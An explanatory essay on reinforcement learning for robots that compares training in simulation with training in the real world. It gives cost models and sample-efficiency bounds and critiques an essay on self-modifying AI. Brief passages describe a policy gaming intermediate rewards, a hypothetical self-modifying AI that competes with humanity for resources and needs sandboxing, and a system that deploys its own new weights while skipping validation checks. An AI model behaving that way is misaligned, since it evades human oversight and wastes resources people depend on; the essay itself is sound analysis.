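# Learning in the real world versus in simulation: speed, cost and irreversibility

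## Learning by trial and error, in a simulator and in the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being told beforehand which actions are right. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior so that later actions tend to score higher. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play backgammon, Go and video games, and they use it widely in robotics.

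A system can practice in a simulator, which is a program that calculates what would follow from each action, or in the real world, where its actions have physical effects. One argument about advanced AI holds that a system able to modify itself would gain nothing by skipping the simulator, since practicing in the real world would make its learning slow again. Most practical experience with this choice comes from robots, which are also the easiest examples for learning the vocabulary.

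### A robot arm and a cube

*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package for training robots in simulation. In one of the package's sample tasks, a robot arm controlled by a neural network learns to lift a cube to a target position. Before training, the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) are arbitrary, and so are the arm's movements.

The network receives an observation, a list of measurements, many times a second. In the cube task, the list contains the position and speed of each joint, the direction and distance from the gripper to the cube and from the cube to its target, and the arm's previous action. The network turns this list into an action, another list of numbers, which the software sends to the motors, for instance as the angle each joint should move to. The rule for choosing an action from an observation is called the policy.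 Here the policy is the network, so changing the network's weights changes the policy.

After each action the software computes a reward, a single number. The designers of the task decide what earns it. Zakka and colleagues use a staged reward: the arm first earns it for bringing the gripper towards the cube, and then for raising the cube to the target height. The staging helps because a beginner almost never lifts a cube by accident. If only a lifted cube counted, nearly every early attempt would score zero, and the scores would give the learner no hint as to which of its failures came closest. (Intermediate rewards bring a risk of their own, since a policy can end up collecting them and nothing else. An arm that hovers beside the cube for ever is a poor lifter with a decent score.)

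A step consists of one observation, one action and its result. A trial, which the technical literature calls an episode, is a whole attempt from the starting position to the end. In *mjlab*, a trial can end because time runs out, a joint goes past its limit, or the robot touches something it should not. A reset then puts the arm and the cube back into a starting state so that another trial can begin.

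None of this is learning yet. The learning lies in the update, when an algorithm takes the steps collected so far and alters the weights. Some algorithms make an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less. Others train a network to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, and then favour the action with the highest prediction. Either way the reward that matters is the total over time. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, write the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

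$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways a trial might go. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Because the sum runs over the whole trial, a policy can profit from an action that costs something at first, such as backing the gripper away to approach the cube from a better angle.

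To find such actions, the learner has to try some that do not currently look best. This is called exploration, and it means deliberately risking mistakes. Those mistakes hardly matter in a simulator, but an exploratory movement on a real robot arm can drive the gripper into the table.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish reacting from learning in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models. While a robot carries out a task, new observations change its next action but not its weights. An arm that tightens its grip when a cube slips has reacted, but its policy is the same as before. A robot can even store records in a memory and use them later without changing its weights. Training is the separate process that uses such records to change the weights.

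### What a physics simulator computes

MuJoCo, the physics engine that *mjlab* uses, keeps two sets of data. One is a fixed description of the scene, including the parts of the arm, their masses and the joints that connect them. The other is the current state, including where everything is and how fast it is moving. The engine uses the state and the motor commands to calculate the forces, including those where the gripper touches the cube and the cube touches the table. It then calculates the accelerations from the forces, advances the scene by a small fraction of a second, and repeats the process.

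The policy acts less often than the physics advances. If the physics engine moves in steps of 5 milliseconds and the policy chooses an action every fourth step, the policy makes fifty decisions per simulated second. Between decisions, *mjlab* runs a fixed routine in which it applies the action, advances the physics by several steps, checks whether the trial has ended, computes the reward, resets the scene if necessary, and produces the next observation. It may also set a new goal or give the robot an unexpected push. The software can also calculate the depth images, colour images and contact forces that a camera or touch sensor would report. All of this is approximate, and the differences between the simulator and the real system, which engineers call the reality gap, can make a policy perform worse on a real arm.

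In exchange, a simulator allows three things that reality does not. One is running faster than real time. A simulator's clock is a number that the program increases, so a computer that takes a tenth of a second to calculate one simulated second produces ten seconds of experience per real second. The program can also pause the clock while the learner computes its next action. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Atari* that the standard test environments for reinforcement learning work like turn-based games, in which nothing changes until the learner acts, whereas a real cube keeps sliding while the network computes.

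A simulator can also run in thousands of copies. *mjlab* stores the states of many independent scenes in one block of data on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip built to do the same calculation many times at once, and advances them all together. Its sample command for training a humanoid robot to move at a requested speed specifies 4,096 copies. According to *UniLab* (2026), a paper on the design of such systems, running large batches of simulated environments on a GPU has become standard practice in robot learning. If each of 4,096 copies ran only at the pace of a real robot, one hour of wall-clock time (time by an ordinary clock) would yield 4,096 hours of experience, a little over 170 days. The ratio of experience to wall-clock time is the speed-up factor. Running more copies does not shorten any single trial, but it lets many trials run at once under the same policy, and the next update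 uses all of them.

A reset in a simulator takes almost no time or effort, because it only overwrites some numbers in the computer's memory. When one copy's trial ends, *mjlab* resets that copy while the rest carry on. A simulator can also restart from any state it has saved, including the moment before something went wrong. If the simulated physics breaks down and produces impossible numbers, *mjlab* saves the last few states so that an engineer can replay the failure. With a real arm, a person or another machine has to fetch the cube from the floor. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts consume time, equipment, energy and human effort, and that a failure can leave the robot in a state from which the original plan cannot continue.

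### Stored experience and human teachers

When steps take a lot of time or money, it matters how much a learner learns from each one. Sample efficiency is the usual term for how little experience, counted in steps or trials, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

On-policy learning uses only experience from the current policy, so the algorithm must discard its old steps and collect new ones each time it updates the policy. Off-policy learning can reuse experience from earlier policies. It usually stores past steps in a replay buffer and draws a sample from it for each update, so a single step can contribute to many updates. Javed and colleagues use a replay buffer on a real robot and reserve part of every sample for the newest steps. Off-policy methods are more complicated and often less stable. An engineer with thousands of simulated arms may well prefer the simpler on-policy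 method, since wasting steps matters less in simulation than with one real arm.

Off-policy learning can also use experience that the learner did not collect, so the buffer can hold recordings of a person doing the task. Cadene and colleagues describe methods that mix such recordings with the robot's own trials.

In imitation learning, a robot learns from human demonstrations. Usually an operator steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while software records what the robot sensed and what the operator made it do. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to produce the action the operator chose for the same observation. This requires no reward, and the robot does little dangerous exploring. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also describes an alternative, which is to infer from the demonstrations what reward the expert was pursuing and then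 learn a policy to obtain it.

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats the quality of demonstrations as an upper bound on how well a policy that only copies them can perform. To exceed that bound, the policy needs a reward, which measures its performance, and trials in which it can learn to increase that reward.

This is one of the main uses of fine-tuning, which means further training a policy that has already had some training. The earlier training may have used a simulator or human demonstrations, and it may have produced a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) mentions the system GR-RL, whose developers filtered recorded data and then used reinforcement learning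 to fine-tune a vision-language-action model for high-precision tasks.

### Three routes in robotics

Javed and colleagues sort the uses of reinforcement learning in robotics into three approaches. In the first, engineers build a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, train a policy there, and deploy it on the robot. In the second, human operators control the robot, and an algorithm learns a policy from the recordings. The third, which they describe as less common, is to learn directly on the robot. They see two advantages in this approach, which are that it needs neither a simulator nor human data and that the robot learns in the environment where it will later work.

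Their own machine follows that last route, and it is a good example because its task also exists in simulation. A small robot with three motors moves the joystick of an Atari game console from around 1980, while a camera watches the game on a screen. Researchers have trained learners on these games for years by connecting them directly to an emulator, a program that imitates the console. An emulator can produce the next frame whenever the learner is ready, but the game on the robot's screen runs at 60 frames per second whether or not the robot has moved the joystick.

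In practice, a robot may start with a policy from a simulator or from human operators and then improve it through its own trials, which makes it debatable whether the robot "learned in the real world".

### What "the real world" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different situations, and a claim about learning in one of them may fail in another.

A physical robot, such as an arm, a car or a drone, can run trials only as fast as its motors and gravity allow. Its owner can get more trials per hour by buying more robots, but each one costs money and needs a way to be reset between trials.

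A live software service with real users is also part of the real world, even if it has no moving parts. Suppose a learner chooses the replies in a customer-service chat. Its code runs at computer speed, and its operator can start a hundred copies in a minute and restore the database from a backup. But customers still reply at human speed, and restoring the backup does not make them forget a rude reply. How closely such a service resembles a simulator depends mostly on how much it involves people. If a program works only with other programs, for example by writing code and running automatic tests on it, its real environment can be nearly as fast and as easy to reset as a simulated one.

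The last situation is a laboratory or a market, where the process itself takes a fixed time. For example, a learner might set the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical. The laboratory can run twenty vats side by side and start each with a fresh culture, which gives the learner a form of copies and resets, but it still has to wait for the bacteria to grow. Markets are worse in one respect, because there is only one of each and the learner cannot undo the effect of a large order on prices. If a firm reports its earnings every three months, the learner gets four results a year from it.

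The Atari robot falls between these cases. Its game is software, so a new game can start without human help, but its motors and screen run in real time.

### Weights, code and hardware

A self-modifying system changes its own parameters, code or design and keeps running in the changed form. The term therefore covers both quite ordinary changes and changes that no robot in the examples above makes to itself.

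Updating weights is the ordinary case, and every learner described so far does it. The network's layout and the learning algorithm stay the same, and anyone who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore the old policy. Producing new weights is still separate from acting on them. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, new weights are candidates that need validation before release, and release alone does not put them in control of a robot. A system that trains new weights and switches to them by itself skips that check.

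Rewriting code goes further, because the system can then change how it learns by altering its update rule, reward calculation, network layout or surrounding software. Something close to this already happens in robotics, where Zakka and colleagues report that AI coding agents wrote several recent contributions to *mjlab*, a tool for training robots, from start to finish. An agent would be modifying itself if it made the same kind of edit to the code that trains or runs it and then ran on the result, which these agents did not do.

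Redesigning hardware means changing the body or the chips, such as by fitting a different gripper, another sensor or a faster processor. Even a simple part takes time to make. The plastic pieces of the Atari robot take about twelve hours to print on a consumer 3D printer. When the plastic gears in its original motors wore out, its builders noticed the wear and had to switch to more expensive motors with metal gears. A system that redesigned its own hardware would have to notice the wear and choose the replacement itself, then get the part made and fitted.

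A simulator can also help with hardware design. *mjlab* can vary the shape and mass of a robot's parts and the strength of its motor control across simulated copies, and Zakka and colleagues suggest using this to design a robot's body together with its policy. A human or automated designer could test thousands of arm designs this way before building one.

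## The argument that skipping simulation makes learning slow again

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could rewrite itself into a version that is better at rewriting, so each round could come faster than the last. In *The Eon of Simulation*, an undated essay that was online by June 2026, Susung Hong objects that this description leaves out what the system is improving towards. Hong is a PhD student at the University of Washington who works on models that generate images, video and 3D scenes. His short essay contains no experiments or figures, so its claim about speed needs more detail before anyone can test it.

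### Efficiency and transferability

Hong starts from the premise that a system improves only at what its environment rewards. A program that practises Go gets better at Go. The same is true of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Hong regards a benchmark as a narrow simulation because it fixes an environment and a measure of success, and whatever scores well survives. A system that can edit its own code has the same limit, because the ability to make edits gives it no information about which ones are worth making.

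He conjectures that how much self-improvement in an environment matters outside it depends on the environment's efficiency (how little time and how few resources it needs to produce solutions) and transferability (how well those solutions work in the outside world). Text did well on both, and he thinks this is why language models improved so fast. A model that learns to predict text doesn't first have to develop senses and movement, as animals did. It also learns from a written record that already holds much of what people know, though he adds that this includes only what people found worth saying. He sees nothing comparable yet for the physical world. YouTube has plenty of video, but it shows what interests people, and data for the other senses and for action is even scarcer.

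Good simulators are scarce, but Hong argues that releasing a self-modifying system to practise in the real world instead would not speed up learning, because skipping the simulator "resets learning to the slow regime". He grants that reality is perfectly transferable by definition, but calls it "slow, irreversible, and expensive to query", where a query is one try of an action to see what happens. Biological evolution faced the same constraints.

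Hong uses "simulation" much more loosely than a roboticist would, to cover benchmarks, bodies of text and even reality. This weakens his best example, language model pretraining. A model in pretraining predicts words that are already written, and its guesses do not change what comes next in the text. That is closer to behavioural cloning than to a robot arm practising on a cube. The success of text is good evidence that a large record, cheap to collect, can replace a lot of experience, but much weaker evidence that a system learning by trial and error needs a simulator. It even slightly supports the case for skipping simulation, since a system that has learned from such a record begins its first real trial with some knowledge.

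### A separate claim about resources and sandboxes

Hong also asks whether anyone should want to release such a system. He thinks self-modifying systems would compete with people for chips and energy, which would probably make them adversaries of humanity. He expects the first ones to resemble a fast-reproducing pathogen more than a villain with a superhuman IQ. He considers it reasonable to keep them in sandboxed simulations, where they cannot affect anything outside, until people understand them well enough and are certain they want them to exist.

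This claim is about danger, and its truth doesn't depend on the claim about speed. A released system could learn slowly and still take a great deal of electricity. If it learned quickly, the reasons for a sandbox would be stronger. The comparison with a pathogen is also slightly at odds with the argument about slow learning, because a system that copies itself quickly can run many trials at once.

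### The premises, stated and unstated

Hong states the first five premises below. He does not state the last four, but the conclusion does not follow without them. Each premise is followed by the kind of evidence that would count against it.

1. *The value of self-improvement depends on the environment's efficiency and transferability.* A system that became more capable across the board by editing its own code, with no new experience and no better test of success, would be a counterexample.
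2. *What a system learns in reality transfers perfectly.* This is true by definition only while the system goes on working where it trained. Suppose a policy learned on one arm and then failed on a second arm of the same model, or on the first arm once its gears had worn. Reality would then be several environments, with gaps between them.
3. *Reality is slow.* For robots this is hard to dispute. The obvious exception is a program that works only with other programs.
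4. *Reality is irreversible.* Many tasks have no mistakes with lasting effects, or have surroundings that return to the starting state by themselves, and for those tasks the premise is false.
5. *Reality is expensive to query.* Cheap robots that practise unattended would tell against this, as would robots whose owners already run them for profit.
6. *The learner needs as many trials as before.* "Before" here means in simulation. The counter-evidence would be a real robot that learned the same skill in a small fraction of the trials.
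7. *The learner brings no useful knowledge to its first real trial.* A direct test would give two robots the same task, one with an untrained network and one with a pretrained network, and count the trials each needed.
8. *The learner cannot run enough trials in parallel.* If several robots pool their experience and the total time falls roughly in proportion to their number, this fails.
9. *A good enough simulator exists already, or takes less time to build than it saves.* Engineers who spend longer on the simulator than the robot would have spent practising have refuted this for their own project.

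The premises about slowness, irreversibility and expense hold for most robots most of the time, but they don't determine how long learning takes. A slow environment holds a learner back only if the learner has to interact with it very many times, and the argument's assumptions about that number are unstated.

### The same dispute in the 1990s

Roboticists argued over most of this long before anyone applied it to self-modifying AI. The best-known slogan in favor of the real world, "the world is its own best model", comes from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) by Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory. He meant that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it appropriately and often enough. Brooks was attacking AI systems that reason over an internal symbolic description, which is different from a simulator used for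 training. His slogan supports the premise about perfect transfer but doesn't address the one about speed.

Brooks could do without a simulator because engineers wrote his robots' behaviour one layer at a time, so the robots did not have to discover it through thousands of trials. The first layer of a robot named Allen kept it away from obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Brooks also rejected the view that AI could skip the long early part of evolution by starting from symbols, which is close to what Hong says text made possible. He argued that symbols without a physical grounding would not match a robot's sensors and motors. Language models have since made that rejection seem too broad for language, though his evidence concerned mobile robots.

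Simulation appealed more to researchers who wanted robots to find their own controllers. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) proposed breeding neural networks to control robots. A computer tests a population of networks on the task, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for many generations. Researchers at the time assumed that running all these tests on a real robot would take far too long, so Harvey and his colleagues recommended simulation for most of them. They wanted the simulator to be based on measurements of the real sensors and motors, include noise at every level, and be checked regularly against the real robot. Even so, they had "strong doubts" about the "long term viability" of simulation. Simulating a medium-resolution camera with motion detection was painfully slow on the computers of 1992, and they expected later robots to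 need more than that.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which Floreano and Mondada used a real Khepera, a small wheeled robot, to evolve a controller that let it move about without collisions. The 100 generations took 39 minutes each, or 65 hours in total. At that pace, a million generations would take about 74 years. Someone would also have to keep the robot powered, return it to its starting place before each trial and repair it when the constant battering broke it.

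Cliff, one of the three who had recommended simulation in 1992, made what is probably the best early objection to it in a 1996 paper with Mataric. According to Jakobi, they agreed that evolution on real robots was prohibitively slow. But they argued that if only a careful, validated simulator guarantees transfer, harder tasks need more complicated simulators. These might run so slowly that they lose their speed advantage, or take more time to design than they save.

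Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, had already tested the careful kind of simulator, using detailed mathematical models of a Khepera with measured parameters. In 1997 Jakobi instead made the simulator as simple as possible. He reasoned that it has to be accurate only about what a controller relies on. The designer therefore models a few features reasonably well and varies everything else at random from trial to trial, so that a controller relying on anything else scores badly. Jakobi evolved controllers in two such simulators, one for a memory task on the Khepera and one for a gantry robot that had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. The controllers that were reliable in simulation also worked on the real robots. This answers Mataric and Cliff for two simple tasks but leaves open how many features a harder task would require. *Bridging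 the gap between robot simulations and reality*, written soon afterwards, suggested that a hybrid of simulated and real tests might be the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

Both positions still have defenders. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), an essay from inside a Google robotics team, gives the usual reasons for simulation: more reproducible statistics, less worry about safety during learning, and no need to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates. By contrast, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are competent enough to do something useful, they can collect experience at work and use it to improve. He is mainly interested in when this "flywheel" will start. Such a robot would practise during hours when its owner wanted it running anyway, so those hours need not count as an extra expense of training.

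### How long each route takes

Mataric and Cliff's objection compares two lengths of time, and a simple model can show when it holds. On the real route, the learner needs $N$ trials. Each lasts $t$ seconds and needs another $d$ seconds for the reset, and $m$ robots share the work:

$$T_{\text{real}} = \frac{N(t+d)}{m}$$

On the simulated route, engineers first spend a time $B$ building the simulator. The learner then runs $S$ simulated trials at speed-up factor $k$, and finally $F$ real trials for fine-tuning:

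$$T_{\text{sim}} = B + \frac{S\,t}{k} + \frac{F(t+d)}{m}$$

The middle term has no $d$, since simulated resets are almost instant, and $k$ already covers parallel copies.

Take an invented task with trials of 10 seconds and resets of 5 seconds, which a learner could master in 100,000 real trials. With one robot, that takes 1.5 million seconds, or 17.4 days without a break. Suppose that the simulator takes 14 days to build, that the learner uses 10 million simulated trials (a hundred times as many, since they are cheap), that the speed-up factor is 10,000, and that 2,000 real trials remain for fine-tuning. The simulated training then takes 2.8 hours and the fine-tuning 8.3 hours, so the whole route takes 14.5 days. The simulator wins by about three days. More robots change the result:

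| Robots | Real route | Simulated route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 days | 14.5 days |
| 2 | 8.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 10 | 1.7 days | 14.2 days |

A second robot is enough to make the real route faster than the simulated one. It nearly halves the time the real route takes but barely shortens the simulated route, because the 14 days of building take up about 97 per cent of that route with one robot. Making the simulator ten times faster would save only two and a half hours.

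Rearranging the two formulas gives the condition under which the simulated route is faster:

$$\frac{(N-F)(t+d)}{m} > B + \frac{S\,t}{k}$$

The left side is the real time that the simulator saves, and the right side is the time it takes to build and run it. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the simulator breaks even at about 83,000 real trials for one robot and about 815,000 for ten. Prior knowledge reduces the same term by cutting the number of trials needed. A single robot that needed only 10,000 trials, because it started with a useful policy, would finish in 1.7 days, the same time as ten robots that started from nothing.

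The speed-up factor decides the outcome only when it is fairly low. In the example with one robot, using the simulator is slower if $k$ is below about 384. Some real projects have a lower speed-up than that. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports about 12 hours of training on four processor cores for a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, and puts the same number of steps at about 44 hours of robot time, a speed-up of less than 4. For a simpler four-legged figure called Ant, the figures are 5 hours and 111 hours, a speed-up of about 22. At that speed-up, the simulated part of the invented task would take more than seven weeks.

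Papers usually count training in steps, and how many hours those steps take depends on how often the policy acts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) says that a stable two-legged gait requires tens of millions of interactions, which would take months of continuous operation on hardware. But the 16 million steps for the Go1 take only 44 hours, because its policy acts a hundred times a second. At that rate, 50 million steps would take about six days. Training would take months only if the policy acted much less often or a lot of time were lost between trials.

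The time between trials can be considerable. Before its main training, *SafeExplorer* pretrains a separate policy for recovering from dangerous positions, and the simulated Ant falls 17,723 times in the process. If a person needed five seconds to stand a real robot up after each fall, that would add almost 25 hours to about 42 hours of movement.

### Measured values for the terms

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that 10 million steps on its low-cost test platform take more than 8 days when only the visual input is real, and about 19 days in the full real system, where the actions are physical too. Because the hardware limits how much faster one platform can run, the paper proposes running several in parallel. Ten platforms would cut the 19 days to about two, provided that they never had to wait for one another and the learner gained as much from their pooled steps as from the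 same number of steps on one platform.

The simulated training itself can be very short. *Squint* (2026), which learns from images, trained for 15 minutes in simulation and reached an average success rate of 96.1 per cent there. On a real robot it succeeded in 91.3 per cent of 80 trials across eight tasks. The term $St/k$ covers those 15 minutes but not the time someone spent preparing the simulated tasks. *SimLauncher* (2025) pretrains a policy in simulation, then fine-tunes it substantially with reinforcement learning on the real robot. It reached near-perfect success on three tasks and outperformed the rival methods on all three.

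Fourteen days is also not a typical building time for every kind of task. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), setting up the simulator took about one working day and served four tasks. For one of these, opening a drawer, people needed about two working days to collect 200 real demonstrations. A policy that combined 20 real demonstrations with about 11 hours of simulated data generation and training succeeded more often on the real robot than one that learned from all 200. Those 11 hours needed no supervision, so they could run overnight. (The comparison is with copying people, so it does not show how a robot learning by real trial and error would have done.)

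If $B$ in the invented example were one day, the simulated route would take 1.2 days and the real one 1.7 days with ten robots, so simulation would again be faster. A day is enough only because other people have already written the physics engine and much of the surrounding software. $B$ excludes those years of work because it counts only what a project has to add.

The model is also crude because it makes the learner finish all its simulated trials before the first real one. *Virtual vs. Real* (2017) describes an algorithm that chooses between a simulated trial and a physical experiment at each step, so it can return to the simulator after a real experiment. It assigns an effort to each option, with more for the physical experiment, and estimates how much each would reveal about the best settings for the real system. It then picks the one that offers more information per unit of effort.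 If its user overstates the effort of simulation, the algorithm may run more physical experiments than it needs, but it still finds the best settings. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) extends the choice to several simulators, where the more accurate ones require more resources. The learner also has a fixed set of real data, and it has to find the best policy for the real environment without exceeding a total simulation budget.

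### Using one simulator for many tasks

Reuse helps the simulated route because engineers spend $B$ only once. With one robot and five tasks like the invented one, the real route takes 87 days and the simulated route 16. Ten robots learn a single task much faster without the simulator, but each further task takes them 1.7 days on the real route and about 0.15 days on the simulated one. The simulated route takes less total time from the ninth task on.

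This assumes that the simulator needs no work for a new task, but someone may have to model a new object or write a new reward. With ten robots, if that work takes more than about 1.6 days per task, the simulated route never catches up, however many tasks there are.

A self-modifying system that had to test every new version of itself would use its simulator heavily, because each version would be like another task. This supports Hong's conclusion more than a single task does. The simulator's advantage shrinks if each version keeps most of what the last one learned, because simulation saves very little time when a version needs only a few hundred real trials to adjust.

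## How many trials a learner needs

Hong assumes that a learner needs as many trials in the real world as in a simulator. Most of the evidence is measured in steps rather than trials, because trials differ in length and some robots learn continuously without separate trials.

### What sample efficiency measures

To measure sample efficiency, a researcher fixes a level of performance and counts the steps a learner takes to reach it. If $J(\pi_n)$ is the average total reward of the learner's policy after $n$ steps, the count for a target level $J_0$ is

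$$N(J_0) = \min\{\,n : J(\pi_n) \ge J_0\,\}$$

One learner is more sample-efficient than another at level $J_0$ if its $N(J_0)$ is smaller. The order can change at a different level, since a learner that reaches a low level quickly may never reach a higher one. The count also leaves out how much computation each step required and how much time training took.

Training runs that take the same wall-clock time can use very different numbers of samples. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, using some 20,000 samples. They compare this with another team's training of a different four-legged robot in simulation, which also took 20 minutes but used 14.7 million samples, about 735 times as many.

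A sample-efficient method can even do much worse than an inefficient one when training time is limited. In one comparison in *Squint*, every method had 15 minutes to learn from simulated camera images. DrQ-v2, a standard choice for sample efficiency in learning from images, never succeeded at lifting a cube. PPO, an on-policy method that uses samples inefficiently, succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time. DrQ-v2 ran in a single simulated environment, as in its original design, while PPO could collect steps from many at once. PPO would not have this advantage with one real robot.

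### The worst case for a table

The cleanest theory concerns a learner that keeps a table. There are $S$ possible states and $A$ possible actions. Each action earns a known reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a random next state, with probabilities the learner does not know. The learner has a generative model, which is a program that returns a random next state for any state and action it requests. The most basic method requests the same number of samples for every pair of state and action, records how often each next state came up, and then calculates the best policy for the resulting table. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples needed is

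$$N \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead still matter, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is also the largest possible total discounted reward, reached by earning a reward of 1 at every step. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best possible total reward from any starting state. The probability of failure, $\delta$, appears only inside the omitted logarithm.

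Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a bound of this form for estimating how much reward each action leads to. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the same order of samples is enough to find a good policy, at every meaningful level of accuracy. A bound like this also needs a proof that no method can always succeed with fewer samples. Azar and colleagues claimed one, but Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in its 2013 version. They supply a new proof for learners that fix their sampling plan in advance. For learners that adapt their requests as they go, they list a separate lower bound from 2020 with the same dependence on $S$, $A$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, so the formula still seems to hold.

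With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the numerator is 10,000 and $(1-\gamma)^3$ is one millionth, so the learner needs about 10 billion samples, or a million for each state-action pair. At ten samples per second, that takes 32 years. The omitted terms would make the figure much higher. Zurek and Chen's explicit guarantee, for a 5 per cent chance of failure, requires about 20,500 times as many samples. Collecting them would take 650,000 years, though the extra factor probably reflects slack in the proof more than a real need.

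Most of the 32 years goes on accuracy. The largest possible total reward in the example is 100, so $\varepsilon = 1$ means coming within 1 per cent of the full range. If $\varepsilon = 10$ is good enough, the count falls to 100 million samples, or 116 days. Writing the tolerance as a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum, so that $\varepsilon = \alpha/(1-\gamma)$, makes the trade clearer:

$$N \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha^2}$$

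Doubling the number of steps that matter doubles the number of samples needed, but halving the permitted error quadruples it, because the learner has to average away the randomness in its samples. When the permitted error is largest, the learner in Li and colleagues' analysis needs on the order of $SA/(1-\gamma)$ samples to do better than a random guess. In the example, that is a million samples, or 28 hours.

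The formula assumes that the learner can start from any chosen state. But to learn what happens when it trips on a stair, a real robot has to get to the stair and trip, so learning about rarely visited states can take many more steps than the formula gives.

### Why practical learners need far fewer

The robot that Smith and colleagues trained has twelve joints. Dividing each joint's range into ten parts gives a trillion states, even without counting joint speeds. At the robot's 20 steps per second, visiting each state once would take nearly 1,600 years. The robot walked after about 17 minutes of data, so it clearly did not learn a table with a separate entry for each state.

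A neural network differs from a table mainly in using the same weights for all states. When an update changes the network's prediction for one knee angle, it also changes the prediction for similar angles, which the robot may never have tried. A table stores each state separately, so updating one entry leaves neighbouring entries unchanged.

This sharing does not require a deep network. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a small four-legged robot that can learn to walk with a much older technique called tile coding. Tile coding covers the space of observations with many coarse, overlapping grids, and observations that fall in the same grid cell share a weight. A single grid that divided each of the robot's 24 measurements into four would have about 281 trillion cells. The robot chose one of eight prepared movements every half second and learned a slow but competent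 walk in about an hour, or roughly 7,200 decisions.

The number of samples needed also depends on how random the environment is. The bound covers the hardest environments, where the learner has to average over very uncertain outcomes, but a robot's joints mostly move as the motors drive them. If the example with 1,000 states had no randomness, one sample for each pair would fill the table. Those 10,000 samples would take 17 minutes instead of 32 years.

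Finally, the bound applies to learning near-perfect behaviour from every state, whereas a walking robot needs only a decent gait in the states that walking leads to.

None of this is guaranteed to hold for a new task. A task whose outcomes are noisy, or where similar observations call for very different actions, could be much closer to the worst case, and an engineer often cannot tell before trying.

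### Why PPO can use billions of steps

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the on-policy method that engineers most often use to train robots in simulation. Like any on-policy method, it discards the steps it has collected after each update, because the new policy chooses different actions and reaches different states, so the old steps gradually stop being evidence about it. Each batch also has to be large, because a good action may be followed by bad luck or a later mistake. It is therefore hard to tell from a few trials which action helped, and PPO can safely make only a small change each time.

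If 4,096 simulated robots each contribute 24 steps to an update, one update uses about 98,000 steps, and 10,000 updates use nearly a billion. Smith and colleagues cite a controller, trained in simulation for the same model of robot they used, that took 1.2 billion steps. That is about four and a half months of experience, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day.

Learners in simulation used many steps partly because nobody had a reason to use fewer, so their step counts are a poor estimate of how many a learner in the real world would need.

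### Using each step more than once

The robots discussed here mostly learn with some version of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method with two kinds of network. The critic predicts the total reward that will follow an action in a given state. The actor is the policy, which the algorithm adjusts towards actions that the critic rates highly. The critic can learn from stored steps taken by any policy, because it uses only the state, action, reward and next state from each step.

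Standard SAC makes one update for each new step. Lupu and colleagues draw 256 stored steps for every update, so each step they collect is used in about 256 updates on average.

A learner can get still more from its data by making several updates per step. The number of updates per step is the update-to-data ratio, and Smith and colleagues raised it to 20 for the critic. The trouble is that the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for a step is

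$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Q(s',a')$ is the critic's own prediction for the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ that the policy would take there. (In practice the prediction usually comes from a slowly changing copy of the critic.) If the critic happens to overrate an action, the actor starts to prefer it, and the inflated prediction enters the targets for the states before it. Trying the action on the robot would expose the error. With twenty updates per step, however, the critic goes over the same few data many times before that correction arrives, and it can also fit accidental details of those data. This is a form of overfitting.

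Several remedies work. REDQ trains a group of critics and uses the lowest prediction from a random few of them. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside it. In simulated tests, Smith and colleagues found that SAC with 20 updates per step and no remedy needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target walking speed, while REDQ needed about 5,000 fewer. Dropout alone did about as well as REDQ, and layer normalisation alone did better. They concluded that using some remedy matters more than which one is used.

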